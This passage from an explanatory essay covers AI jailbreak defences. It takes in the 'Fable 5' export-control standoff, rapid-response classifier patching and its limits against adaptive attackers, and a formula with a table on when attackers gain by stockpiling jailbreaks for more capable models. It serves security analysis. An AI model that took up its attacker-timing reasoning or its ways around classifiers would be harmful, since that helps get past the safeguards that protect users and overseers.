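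The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* noted that a single filter aimed at one technique had ended an 18-day standoff. Anthropic reportedly accepted other conditions too. The Center for AI Safety describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, recorded the company's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

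### The argument over severity

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. In the company's later tests, much weaker models reproduced the results, which supports that view. Security expert Bruce Schneier went further and argued that Fable 5 itself was only an incremental improvement. In a piece quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), he wrote that other models can match it with better supporting software and that open models are less than a year behind.

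Critics worried less about what Amazon had extracted than about how soon somebody had got past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. 0DIN, which sells a security scanner for AI models, added that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue had worked on Fable 5 on the first day. That count is hard to interpret without knowing what each jailbreak unlocked, and 0DIN benefits commercially if the problem looks serious.

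An early narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a broad one is close. Anthropic's classifiers had a wide safety margin, so attackers could get something past them in many ways without reaching anything dangerous. At the end of June, the company still knew of no universal jailbreak.

The episode also changes the offence-defence balance, because a government that reacts this strongly makes even minor jailbreaks harmful to the defender. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best public model for 18 days over a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing. Anthropic warned that if governments applied the same standard to every company, they would essentially stop new releases.

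### Patching from a few examples

A developer that finds a new jailbreak may have only a few examples of it. In rapid-response training, a language model generates many more by applying the same trick to other requests and varying the wording. The developer mixes these with similar-looking harmless requests, trains a classifier on the mixture, and checks that the classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests. The developer can then deploy it for all users at once. The main model stays the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it or retest all its other abilities.

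The method's success depends on how far the classifier generalises. New requests that use the same trick are the easiest case, and Anthropic's figure of more than 99 per cent applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Related tricks are harder: training on GPT-Red's attacks gave GPT-5.6 only partial protection against unfamiliar ones, even though it used a vast number of attacks rather than a few examples.

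Attackers who adapt to a patch are the hardest to stop. Developers trained Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign on attacks prepared in advance, and adaptive attackers beat them almost every time. A patch based on known jailbreaks helps mainly against people who reuse those jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training.

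Patching a known jailbreak can still help a lot, because most attackers copy techniques rather than invent them. But a patched jailbreak may still work occasionally. If it succeeded at random once in 100 attempts, an attacker would have about a 40 per cent chance of success before 50 failed attempts were flagged. The patch therefore works much better when the developer also closes flagged accounts. Anthropic adds that the rare replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

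The harmless requests that patches block can also add up. If each patch made the classifier block one more harmless request in 10,000, 20 patches would raise the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points, four times the entire refusal rate of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A developer can reverse some of this increase by retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did in biology.

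A fix for one model may not protect the next. A public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI's difficulty with GPT-5.5 also shows that a fix that works in testing does nothing if the deployed system isn't configured to use it. Developers therefore have to keep old attacks and rerun them on every release.

### When an attacker should wait

Patching gives attackers a reason to hold back. Someone who uses a good jailbreak today may reveal it, whereas someone who saves it may be able to use it on a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this choice into a simple model. If the attacker waits d months, the expected value of the jailbreak is

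U = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, where h is its half-life in months. The second is what a working jailbreak would be worth, where t is the time AI capabilities take to double. A jailbreak is worth 1 today, and its worth rises by 1 with each doubling.

To find the best delay, take the logarithm of U and set its rate of change to zero:

1/(t + d) − (ln 2)/h = 0, so d = h/ln 2 − t

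If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The term h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average life, so the rule is to wait for the average life minus one doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, the results are:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
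|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | about a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker's best delay before using it is 13 months, even though it will probably have stopped working by then. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. If jailbreaks lasted as long as the zero-days in Ablon and Bogart's data, which had a half-life of almost five years, the best delay would be six and a half years.

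If attackers behave this way, developers do not see the best jailbreaks. Public competitions and logs would overstate how secure a system is, and a much more capable model might suddenly face many strong attacks soon after its release. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumptions. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, an attacker holding a jailbreak with a one-year half-life would wait nine months instead of 13, and would immediately use any jailbreak with a half-life below about five and a half months. If the value of misuse doubled each time capabilities doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount, the attacker should wait indefinitely whenever the half-life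 exceeded the doubling time.

The model also treats the jailbreak's survival and the growth in capabilities as smooth and independent. In practice, both may depend on the release of a new AI model. An attacker waiting for a stronger model needs the jailbreak to survive that release, which is when the developer is likely to introduce new safeguards. The jailbreak's half-life may therefore be short for anyone who hopes to use it on the next generation of models.

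Open-weight models further weaken the case for waiting. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag stays at g months, a closed model is worth 1 + d/t to the attacker and an open one 1 + (d − g)/t, so the jailbreak adds only g/t. That amount doesn't grow with time, while the chance that the jailbreak still works falls. An attacker who can use an open model for the same work therefore gains more by using the jailbreak now. Waiting makes more sense for an attacker whose plan needs an ability that no current model has.

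Fast patching doesn't necessarily make a hidden jailbreak stop working sooner. Anthropic could fix Amazon's technique within weeks because it had the report. A jailbreak that nobody has used leaves nothing in the logs, and it stops working only if someone else finds it or a general improvement happens to block it. Bounties and the developer's own automated attacks may do more against stockpiled jailbreaks than a quick response team can, because they can find a jailbreak before an attacker uses it.

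### Better designs or more upkeep

AISI and Davies credit the progress since 2023 to effort and investment by developers, not to more capable models. The strongest evidence is that one model took five hours to jailbreak for biology but 10 minutes for other subjects. The network was the same in both tests, so its architecture can't explain the thirtyfold difference. More capable models may even be easier to attack if they can process a language or code that their filters can't.

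This doesn't settle whether developers have found better designs or simply worked harder, because both cost money. AISI names three causes of the improvement: new kinds of safety training, added monitors such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The first two are design changes, and the third is upkeep. Upkeep alone doesn't easily explain Cunningham and colleagues' results, since their final system needed far less computing power than the old one and testers found fewer serious flaws in it.

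The difference between companies seems to come more from investment. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI published alongside its leaderboard consists entirely of defences that leading developers already run. Developers whose models were jailbroken for less than $300 could therefore have done better by adopting their competitors' existing defences and paying people to maintain them. Anthropic's defences need a lot of maintenance, including a team that monitors jailbreak reports around the clock.

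Researchers could test whether a system's protection comes mainly from its design or from upkeep. They would stop patching a well-guarded system and have equally skilled attackers return every few months with the latest tools. Jailbreaks would become much easier if the protection had come mainly from upkeep, and would stay difficult if it had come mainly from the design. The history of Anthropic's classifiers hints at the first result. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of human attacks, but an automated search later beat a newer version with $330 worth of queries. The comparison is very imperfect because the versions differed and the attackers' accounts were exempt from bans, but it suggests that even a good design needs regular replacement.
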